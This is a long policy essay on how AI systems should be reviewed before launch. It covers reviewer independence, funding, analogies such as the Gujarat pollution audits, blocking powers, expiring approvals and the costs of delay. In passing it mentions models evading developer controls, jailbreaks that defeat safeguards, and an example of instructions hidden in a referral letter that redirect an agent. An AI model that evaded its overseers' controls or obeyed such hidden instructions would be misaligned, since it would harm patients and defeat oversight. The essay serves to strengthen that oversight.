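A short review can be useful. All six DeepMind reviewers could see on their first reading that the safety case was incomplete, and their initial notes already included many of the problems they later analysed. A few days may be enough to find a serious hole in an argument, but not to conclude that the argument for a class 5 system has none. A brief review that ends in approval therefore needs much more scrutiny than one that ends in objections.

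## Who should conduct the review

The people who understand an AI system best usually work for the company that built it, and the company usually gains from a launch. Outsiders have less to gain, but they start out knowing much less and may never see the most important records. The four main kinds of reviewer deal with this trade-off differently. The classes in the table are those of the sample scale:

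| Reviewer | Strongest case | Main weakness | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate team inside the company | Knows the system and can start before first deployment | Executives can overrule the team or disband it | Classes 2 and 3 |
| A private or non-profit auditor | Has specialist skills and has seen other companies' systems | Needs the company's permission to see anything, and often its money | Class 4, and class 5 with government help |
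| A licensed verification organisation | Can lose its licence for poor work | The company may still choose and pay it | Classes 4 and 5, once a licensing scheme exists |
| A government body | Has secret information about threats and no client to please | Struggles to match private salaries, and politicians can interfere | Class 5, alongside a separate organisation |

An internal team can start work on the day a model finishes training, without first agreeing a contract or confidentiality terms. For the many systems in class 2, most organisations can afford only an internal review.

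A company can ignore or disband its own review team. According to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. Those groups may do the work just as well, but staff who expect a reorganisation have a reason not to annoy the executives who will carry it out.

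Few developers have committed in writing to anything stronger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Only Anthropic documented a position like a dedicated risk officer, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. These scores measure what companies have published. Some may do more in practice, but a company can quietly drop an audit team that its framework never mentioned.

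Governance should be one of the easier things to fix because it doesn't depend on new science. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best governance commitment any of its peers had made would score 75% on governance, while the median company scored 20%.

An organisation can use more than one kind of reviewer. Brundage and colleagues describe how dairy cooperatives test raw milk, processors test it again when it arrives, and regulators take random samples. A later test may catch contamination that an earlier one missed, because the testers use different methods and have different incentives. This works only if each tester actually tests the milk instead of relying on the previous tester's certificate.

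### Breaking independence into parts

A company can call almost any reviewer independent. It is more useful to ask seven questions whose answers somebody can check:

| Question | Reassuring answer | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the reviewer? | A regulator, or board members with no stake in the launch date | The manager of the product |
| Who pays? | A shared fund, or the company at a fixed fee agreed in advance | The company, with more work likely if the review goes well |
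| Who sets the scope? | The reviewer can add questions and systems | The company fixes the systems, dates and questions |
| Who may publish? | The reviewer, who can publicly dispute any redactions | The reviewer, if the company approves |
| Where have the reviewers worked, and where will they work next? | They disclose past jobs and agree to a gap before taking a new one | One of them is applying for a job at the company |
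| Do they own shares in it? | No | Yes, or options they can't sell yet |
| Did they help design the safeguards? | No | They built the filter they are testing |

An evaluator can be independent in one respect but not in another. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A month earlier, Anthropic had announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that Accenture already had a separate deal to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, and that the two companies' press releases didn't address the possible conflict. Accenture could own no shares in Anthropic and still lose business by upsetting it. Its evaluators may still be rigorous, but readers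 of their reports should know how much the other deal is worth.

The best-known precedent is Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from consulting for it. Brundage and colleagues point out that the consulting did damage because it gave Andersen more income to lose if it upset Enron, and because Andersen sometimes had to audit work it had helped design.

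Conflicts of interest from jobs and shares are hard to avoid in a field this small. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note that some qualified assessors will come from AI companies and will own shares they can't sell for some time. Excluding everyone who has worked for a frontier developer would also exclude many of the people who know where to look for problems. A reasonable compromise is to bar anyone with shares, let former employees review other teams' work after a gap of a year or two, and publish everyone's employment history with the report.

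### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that these details matter comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat requires highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement in a two-year randomised trial with 473 plants.

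The 240 plants in the control group carried on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of the measurements and leave a small profit. Plants in the control group reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was less than the work should have cost.
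3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

In the control group, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. The new arrangement cut false reports by about 80%, to roughly 6%. Some firms audited plants in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come simply from using more honest firms.

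Average pollution in the treatment group also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of reductions at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

Gujarat already had most of the rules that people now propose for AI auditors. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and recertification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for filing inaccurate reports. Even so, more than a quarter of the audits in the control group were false. Licensing and rotation may help, but they weren't enough while plants hired their own auditors and hardly anyone checked the results.

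Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. With a higher fee but no checks, for example, an auditor could take the money and skip the measurements.

It would be hard to copy the accuracy payments for AI, because two competent reviewers can honestly disagree about whether an accident would kill 40 people or 400, whereas two engineers who sample the same chimney ten days apart should get similar readings. Paying reviewers to agree might just teach them to guess each other's answers. But much of a review is checking facts, such as whether a test gave the result in the report. A second team could repeat a random fifth of that work without telling the first team which fifth.

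### Two sign-offs that failed

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. According to Brundage and colleagues, the FAA, which also regulates aircraft, had gradually delegated more of its certification work to Boeing employees, until Boeing was certifying 96% of the aircraft's parts. These employees were supposed to represent the FAA's interests, but in internal surveys, 39% perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Managers often overruled technical experts who raised concerns.

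On paper, these employees answered to the regulator, but Boeing decided their pay and promotions. A company that relies on an internal team for a class 3 review should check who decides its reviewers' pay and promotions. If the head of the product can influence their bonuses, they don't have separate management, even if they report to someone else on the organisation chart.

A reviewer can also pass most tests of independence and still do no real work. In September 2006, a Nimrod aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave, found serious faults in the aircraft's safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence with QinetiQ as the independent adviser. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified" but presented the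 task as finished.

QinetiQ supported the sign-off anyway. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had not read BAE's reports or otherwise checked the work, and that it had sent an inadequately briefed employee to the meeting where the ministry accepted the safety case. QinetiQ had also never clarified its role, and everyone involved could point to somebody else who was supposed to have checked.

A simple defence against superficial reviews is to make reviewers sign a list of what they read, which tests they repeated, how many hours they spent and which hazards remain unresolved. Signing such a list without doing the work is much harder than signing a page that says "reviewed and supported".

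### Who should pay

AI evaluators currently depend on philanthropy and payments from AI companies. Brundage and colleagues think that auditors paid by the company they audit pose a serious risk of rubber-stamping, but they don't recommend a replacement because few alternatives have been tested directly. The Gujarat trial is one of those few tests.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a shared fund that would both select and pay the assessors. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimated at $10–50 million in 2025. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and would rotate assessors after a set period. This resembles the Gujarat arrangement. But if contributions were voluntary, a company could threaten to leave whenever the fund sent it a demanding assessor, so the scheme would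 probably need the backing of a law or a long contract.

Insurers are another possibility. They lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have a good reason to pay for an accurate review. But an insurer whose policy pays out at most $100 million has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $200 million or $200 billion, so this arrangement suits class 3 and 4 systems better than class 5.

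The customers who would suffer from a failure could also pay for the review. Two hundred hospitals buying the same prescription agent could raise $400,000 for a joint review by contributing $2,000 each. But each hospital would prefer to let the others pay and then read the report, so a hospital association or a large buyer would have to organise the review.

### The evaluators available in 2026

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on safety evaluation of frontier AI at specialist non-profits and government institutes. METR had roughly 21–50 staff and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15–20. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

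These groups rarely get as much time as they need. NPR reported that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit that schedule, then got only four days. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another non-profit, said that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

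METR takes no payment from AI companies for its assessments, but money is only one of the ways a reviewer can depend on a company. Its investigation of the Hugging Face breach for OpenAI is a good example, because METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms unusually clearly:

- **Payment:** METR took no fee but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments.
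- **Access:** Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work.
- **Scope:** OpenAI set the dates that METR could investigate. Its own handling of the incident and its plans to prevent another were outside the scope.
- **Publication:** OpenAI could remove any non-public information. METR could state whether the removals affected its conclusions, and it said that they did not, except where the report noted otherwise.

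OpenAI helped in some ways the terms didn't require. The original plan was for two days on site, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. However, the investigation didn't cover everything a launch decision would depend on. Greenblatt (2026), in a post also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explains that the investigators didn't assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. The report is therefore not evidence that OpenAI has fixed the problem.

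METR also acknowledged that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This concern affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, although it stood by its conclusions. An evaluator that needs developers' permission to investigate risks losing future access if it criticizes them, even if they don't pay it.

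Anthropic's newer agreement with METR deals with some of this. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluators. First-tier evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. METR is in the third tier, with similar publication rights and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. SecureBio is in the first tier, so two evaluators can both be called "independent" but have very different freedom to criticise the company they evaluate.

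Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the designs of the models. Anthropic says it withholds the designs because they are likely to leak. That is a fair concern, but a model's design can affect how dangerous it is. Anthropic also still chooses its own evaluators.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

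OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), its research leaders said an investigation had found a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described publicly. The leaders also said the firings were unrelated to raising safety concerns, and that many OpenAI researchers work productively with outside safety groups.

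The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI gave its reason only verbally, citing how Korbak had communicated with METR, and never specified which messages it objected to. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its models' designs to Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked with METR on the investigation. Security staff asked to see their phones and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, a private messaging app. OpenAI said it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. Balesni said that OpenAI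 had authorised the conversations with Greenblatt and that the material shared contained no company secrets. Wang said that OpenAI's stated reason was repeated access to an executive's email, and that the one sensitive message had been opened by mistake and reported immediately. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the press.

Outsiders can't tell who is right because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. But Korbak said that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. If that is true, future reviewers will learn less, whatever the reason for the firings.

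Clear rules would have helped either way. Before a review begins, the company should state in writing who may talk to the reviewers, through which channels, and what is off limits. An employee who follows the rules has some protection, and a company that fires someone for breaking them can point to the rule. METR has proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff. Reviewers should insist on these interviews for class 4 and 5 systems, because an engineer is unlikely to describe a faulty monitor with a manager in the room.

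### Government reviewers or licensed private ones

Members of Congress disagree about who should examine the most capable models. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, favours government review. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the lead sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, want the largest developers to hire licensed private verifiers.

The main arguments for government review are the government's power and information. A government can compel a company to open its records, and it may know which groups are trying to make a biological weapon. It also doesn't depend on the developer for its next contract. The UK institute's quick success against GPT-5.6's safeguards suggests that a government body with enough money and staff can have the necessary skill.

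Brundage and colleagues argue for private auditors with public oversight. They say that private firms can pay higher salaries and expand faster, and that spreading authority among several bodies makes politically motivated investigations less likely. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models without an interagency review, which supports the last point. Boeing's case, however, shows the risk of a government delegating so much that it can no longer judge the work.

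Licensed verifiers would face a problem similar to the one in Gujarat, where auditors also needed a certificate and could lose it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would still hire its verifier. The bill has stronger rules on conflicts of interest than Gujarat had, but a verifier would still have a reason to avoid awkward findings if it wanted to keep a very large client. The natural fix is to combine the two proposals, so that private organisations do most of the reviews while a government body assigns reviewers to developers, sets the fees and repeats a random sample of the work. The government would need far fewer experts than if it did every review itself, though it would need some very good ones.

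OpenAI has endorsed part of the private approach. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI supports the bill's audit requirement, the first time it has backed a federal mandate of this kind. The bill's most expensive duty applies only to the very largest developers, so the immediate cost would fall on OpenAI and its main competitors rather than on smaller developers, some of whom may suspect that large companies welcome rules only they can afford.

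The worry about small companies is stronger if every high-severity system needs a specialist review before launch. If 300 qualified people spent half their time on reviews, they could provide 1,800 person-months a year. METR's investigation of automated research at Anthropic took about ten person-months. At that rate, the field could do 180 reviews a year. That might be enough for the frontier developers, but not if thousands of hospitals, banks and power companies also needed reviews.

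Large developers would probably get reviewers first. They can reserve them a year ahead, and they have the unreleased models that researchers most want to study. Brundage and colleagues say assessors already choose projects partly by how much they expect to learn. A company with $10 billion in revenue could also easily afford the fee, while a start-up that has to wait six months for a reviewer may run out of money before one is available.

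Small companies can build class 4 systems, so exempting them would solve this problem but could leave such systems unreviewed. It would be better to assign reviewers by severity class instead of by who can pay most, and to let customers reuse a review of a shared model so that each customer examines only its own setting. The reviewer shortage should also ease with time. The history of product testing suggests that demand for qualified laboratories eventually produces them, although it often took legal requirements to get every manufacturer to use them. A few large firms now dominate that business.

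### A rule for an ordinary company

Most organisations that deploy AI will never get a visit from METR. A regional hospital group or a lender with 300 employees can still follow one rule: *nobody who gains from the launch may choose, pay, instruct or overrule the reviewer, and if no suitable reviewer is available, the company shrinks the deployment until one is.*

In practice, this could work as follows:

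1. A board member with no responsibility for the product selects the reviewers and agrees a fixed fee. The reviewers send their report to the whole board.
2. The company hires for the harm first and for AI expertise second. For the prescription agent, a clinical pharmacist from an unconnected hospital and an experienced software tester would find more than a general AI consultant who has never seen a drug chart. Universities, professional bodies and similar companies in other regions are good places to look.
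3. The company asks its supplier for any outside review of the underlying model, including the scope and the list of what the reviewers didn't examine. This can save work, but it doesn't replace a review of the company's own setting.
4. The reviewers sign a record of what they read and tested, and somebody else repeats a random fifth of the tests.

For class 2 and most class 3 systems, a company can do all of this with its own staff and one or two outsiders. A class 4 system needs a separate organisation that can spend several months on the review. If the company can't find one, it should change the system before it considers lowering the standard. For example, it could limit the prescription agent to a small clinic that makes five dose changes a day. If the software can't reach any other clinic's patients, the same assumptions put the worst credible accident at 0.6 deaths instead of 1,200,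 which makes the agent a class 3 system. A separate department could then review it, and the company could look for a class 4 reviewer before adding a second clinic.

A company with a class 5 system has no such substitute. If it can't get specialist reviewers and can't make the system smaller or less capable, it should wait to launch.

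## From the review's findings to the launch decision

If a review ends with "we have some concerns about the monitoring", the developer may take that as permission to launch when the reviewers meant it as a reason to wait. It's safer to have reviewers recommend one of five results, and to settle beforehand what each requires in writing:

| Result | When it fits | What goes in writing |
|---|---|---|
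| Launch | The safety case holds for the planned use | The exact version and settings, the remaining risk, who accepts it, and an expiry date |
| Launch with conditions | The case holds only while certain things stay true | Each condition, who checks it, and what happens if it fails |
| Limited release | The case holds for fewer users or permissions | The limit, how the software enforces it, and what evidence would justify widening it |
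| Delay | The case has a gap that the developer can probably fix | What is missing, who will judge the fix, and a date for the next decision |
| Refusal | No available safeguard makes the risk acceptable | The harm pathway responsible, and what would have to change before the developer asks again |

Each condition must be one that somebody can check. An inspector can check that the prescription agent makes at most 400 dose changes a day and sends no order until a pharmacist has opened it, but not whether pharmacists "review orders carefully". The limit of 400 comes from the earlier accident formula. If a fifth of changes were wrong for 30 days and 2% of wrong doses were fatal, 400 changes a day would cause 48 deaths, just under a class 5 threshold of 50.

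Delaying a launch until an impossible condition is met amounts to refusing it. When the US government forced Anthropic's Fable model offline in June 2026, officials said it could return once Anthropic fixed a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. The blogger thezvi argued in *AI #173* that no fix was possible, because a model that can write secure code can also find the holes in insecure code. Fable came back on 1 July, so either the problem was more fixable than thezvi argued or officials accepted less than they had asked for. A written test for the fix would have shown which of these happened.

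Delays that a company imposes on itself can be just as vague. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original start date and that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough. The article still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company also disclosed a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

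### Who can stop a launch

The weakest arrangement is advice that management can ignore. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee began close to this. In May 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee would make recommendations to the full board, and its four leaders included the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024).

A duty to answer in writing is stronger and takes little extra work. Management can still launch against the reviewers' advice, but must first give its reasons for rejecting each recommendation. An executive who has to sign a statement that the shutdown procedure won't be tested because the test would take two days may decide to run the test.

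In September 2024, OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* described an independent board committee that could, with the full board, delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, led the committee, and the update did not list Altman among its members. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), Kolter still led the committee two years later, and it had the final say on new models, including Astra. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, was about to join. He had just said publicly that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

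OpenAI's board committee has the power to delay releases, and at least one member might be willing to use it. But under the 2024 arrangement, company leaders brief the committee on the safety tests, so it learns about problems from the people whose launch it might delay. Independent reviewers should report to such a committee directly. The power to delay releases also would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which mostly involved a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. A board committee needs the same power over training and internal use.

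A written answer to the review's findings is probably enough for classes 2 and 3 on the sample scale. For classes 4 and 5, a board committee should be able to stop the launch. But the committee won't use that power if the whole board wants to go ahead, which is the main argument for a regulator that can block a system.

### How hard should blocking be?

Anthropic has put forward two different answers, the first in a draft bill that it circulated in Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported in October 2026 that, under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

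Critics thought this put far too much of the burden on the government. In comments collected in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Nathan Calvin said that officials would have to show why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI also found the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but warned that a president who disliked a particular company could abuse an emergency shutdown power.

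Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, made a similar point about abuse, but accepted that the bar can't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He also pointed out that the draft lets a court halt internal use. That is a real improvement on rules that begin at public release. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces Cimino's reply, which thezvi disputes there.

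Imminent harm is a poor test for a launch decision, because the harm may be two years away and depend on attackers who haven't yet tried the model. A 5% chance that a model helps somebody kill thousands of people within two years would be a very good reason to delay it, but a judge might not call that harm imminent. The developer also holds most of the evidence, so if the government has to prove the danger, every missing test result makes the launch harder to block.

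The second answer came six weeks after the bill leaked, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026). The essay outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Under the proposal, the government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was "unacceptable", a much lower threshold than "imminent". Amodei wanted a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions.

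This is an outline, and "unacceptable" still needs a definition. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the blocking power but thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable because risk assessment is so immature. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the required tests but worries that they will have no force. A law could address that worry by stating which test results would block a launch.

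The dispute is partly about whether the company or the regulator has to wait while they argue. thezvi wants the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue later. The FRONTIER Act is closer to this approach. amuseonx, in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, describes emergency restrictions for imminent catastrophic risk, followed by administrative review and limited court review. A reasonable compromise would let a regulator delay a launch for perhaps 14 days if it gives written reasons, then require it to persuade a judge to extend the hold. A two-week delay is tolerable if the regulator is wrong, and the limit makes it harder to punish a company indefinitely.

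### When the developer and the reviewers disagree

Many disagreements are about facts, such as which version the reviewers tested. Brundage and colleagues would give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. Five working days is probably enough, and the reviewers should list every change they make in response.

If the developer and the reviewers disagree about a system's class, they should find the input that causes the disagreement. Suppose the developer of the prescription agent estimates 6 deaths and the reviewers estimate 1,200. The developer assumed that 1% of changes would be wrong for 3 days, and the reviewers assumed 20% for 30 days. An estimate of inherent severity has to use the longer period, so even the developer's 1% gives 60 deaths. If class 5 starts at 50 deaths, the agent is in class 5 and they don't need to agree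 on the error rate. If class 5 starts at 1,000, the error rate matters, and they can look for evidence on it.

If the developer and the reviewers still disagree, the higher severity class should stand until a second reviewer that neither side chose has looked at the disputed input. This gives the developer a reason to supply evidence quickly instead of waiting for the reviewers to give up.

A dispute about the verdict is different, because the two sides may agree on the risk and disagree about whether to accept it. Reviewers have no special authority on that question, which is for whoever can stop the launch to decide. If that person or committee overrules the reviewers, the record should contain both opinions and a signed explanation. For class 4 and 5 systems, the public version should include them too, because people who might be harmed have a strong interest in knowing that the board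 launched the system after reviewers recommended a delay.

### What to publish and what to hold back

Brundage and colleagues suggest a standard report structure that covers scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The board and executives, and sometimes regulators, would get the full text, while outsiders would get a summary or redacted version. That version should also give the severity class, the conditions, the expiry date and any unresolved disagreement. Pharmacists, for example, may not realise how much their check matters if they never learn that the approval depends on them opening every order.

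A useful test for a security redaction is whether the passage would help somebody cause harm. Working attack instructions, the details of a monitor and the arrangements for storing a model's weights usually meet this test. Once the developer has fixed a safeguard, the reviewers can usually disclose that it failed. If the safeguard is still unfixed, they can withhold the method that defeated it and set a date for publishing that method.

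Patients' records and trade secrets may also need to be redacted, but each redaction should be labeled as security, privacy or commercial. Otherwise a company can withhold an embarrassing result by calling it a security matter. The reviewers should decide whether each label is fair.

### Why approval should expire

Brundage and colleagues say an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. They would combine occasional deep reviews of slow-changing things, such as a company's safety culture, with reviews after major events and automated monitoring of settings that change constantly.

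An approval also needs an expiry date, because one of its assumptions could fail without anyone noticing. If the approval isn't renewed by then, the system should switch to a safer mode. The prescription agent might keep drafting changes but lose the ability to send them, which disrupts a hospital less than a sudden shutdown.

Six kinds of change should reopen the classification sooner:

| Change | Example | What to look at first |
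|---|---|---|
| New tools or permissions | The agent can start prescriptions as well as change them | New harm pathways |
| Much wider reach | It makes more than 400 changes a day | The worst credible outcome |
| A model update | The supplier replaces the underlying model | Capability tests and safeguards |
| A new user group | A children's hospital starts using it | The harm from each error |
| An incident | A pharmacist catches an order for daily methotrexate | Pathways that the assessor excluded |
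| A new method of attack | Instructions hidden in a referral letter change what the agent does | Safeguards, and any new pathway |

Reopening doesn't have to mean a full review. Somebody outside the project can often establish within a day that the class hasn't changed. For example, a new attack may raise the residual risk a lot without changing the class, since the class is already based on the assumption that the safeguards fail. The comparison should always be with the version the reviewers approved, because small changes add up.

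Developers of general-purpose models also need several decisions before there is anything to release. Caputo and colleagues would assess a model at these points:

1. Before pretraining, developers forecast its abilities from the planned computing power, data and design. They assign a provisional tier and start protecting the model against theft. Such forecasts are less reliable for specialised models, such as those for biology, and for models that improve by reasoning longer.
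2. During pretraining, they test partly trained versions to see whether the forecast was too low.
3. After pretraining, they test the finished base model.
4. After post-training, the later stage that shapes how the model behaves and what it refuses, they test it again and consider release.
5. After release, they reassess it if the threats change or new techniques make it more capable.

An organisation should also decide whether its own staff can start using the model for real work. Amodei's proposal provides for this decision by requiring a risk assessment at the start of training and another at internal deployment.

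Reassessing every old model whenever a new technique appears would take a lot of work. Caputo and colleagues suggest grouping similar models and testing one from each group. Researchers still have to establish whether models trained with similar amounts of computing power and data respond alike.

### The cost of waiting

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days later. METR's deepest investigation at the company took 11 weeks, or 77 days. If a new model were ready every 48 days and one team reviewed each that thoroughly, the team would finish fewer than five of the seven or eight reviews needed each year, and the backlog would keep growing.

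A second team would clear the queue, but each model would still launch 77 days late because its review takes 11 weeks. Starting the review before the model is final would help more. If the reviewers spent the first seven weeks on the company's controls, the harm pathways and early versions of the model, only 28 days of review would remain once the final version existed.

Suppose each new model provides $1 million a day more in benefits than the model people already have. A 77-day wait then costs $77 million, and a 28-day wait $28 million. If a serious failure would do $10 billion of harm, the longer wait is worthwhile if the review cuts the chance of that failure by more than 0.77 percentage points, and the shorter wait if it cuts the chance by more than 0.28. The dollar figures are invented, and the 48 days is a single interval between two quite different models. But release intervals are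 getting shorter elsewhere too. In a July memo quoted by PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), OpenAI's chief research officer wrote that release cycles "have come down greatly".

Amodei's proposed speed limit could leave time for such a review. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. The 28-day version of the review would fit within that wait, but the 77-day version would fit only if the wait lasted at least 77 days. Both would take longer than the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself as an experiment. The wait would apply only to capabilities research, so a company could still release the model to the public during the review unless another rule prevented it.

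Estimates of how much this would delay AI development are rough. Lifland projects that a 60–90 day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. Using a model from the same forecasting group, Gould and Bostock (2026) find in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The delay is limited because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use.

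There is a serious case against long reviews. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes of a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and thinks AI could cure most major diseases within a decade. If that is even partly right, some people will die because a useful system arrived three months late, and their deaths will not be recorded in any incident database. Caputo and colleagues agree that benefits should count, but they find them harder to measure than the risks and would concentrate on harm until the methods improve. That is a reasonable way to set a severity class, but using it to decide on a launch would bias every close decision towards delay.

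Long delays in safety review can also amount to a ban that nobody voted for. amuseonx imagines a city where only three firms may inspect bridges, every appointment takes nine months, and an engineer whose design fails never learns why. A start-up might not survive a similar system for AI, though large companies could. Setting a deadline for reviewers and requiring written reasons for every refusal would remove much of the problem.

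Competition with China is a weaker objection to holding back releases than it seems. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American developers, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held new models back for longer, Chinese developers would have less to learn from, so the gap might not shrink. American companies would still lose some revenue.

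Staged release recovers part of the benefit lost by waiting. In the example above, if a small group of vetted users received 30% of the benefit during the 77 days, the cost of waiting would fall from $77 million to about $54 million. A developer can't restrict access to published weights, and even when access is restricted, unauthorized users can get in. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Anthropic, says that a group on the chat service Discord got into the restricted Mythos Preview on its first day.

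Each stage also needs its own classification and review, since even the first is real use. The prescription agent could start in the clinic that makes five changes a day, where the worst credible accident is class 3, and grow to 400 changes a day after a class 4 review. At that rate, about eight days without a serious error would be good evidence that such errors affect fewer than one change in 1,000, if somebody checked every change. Those eight days would give almost no evidence about the risk of a faulty update that has a 1 in 50 chance of arriving in any year. The hospital would need a drill with a planted fault to find out how quickly its staff could stop such an update.
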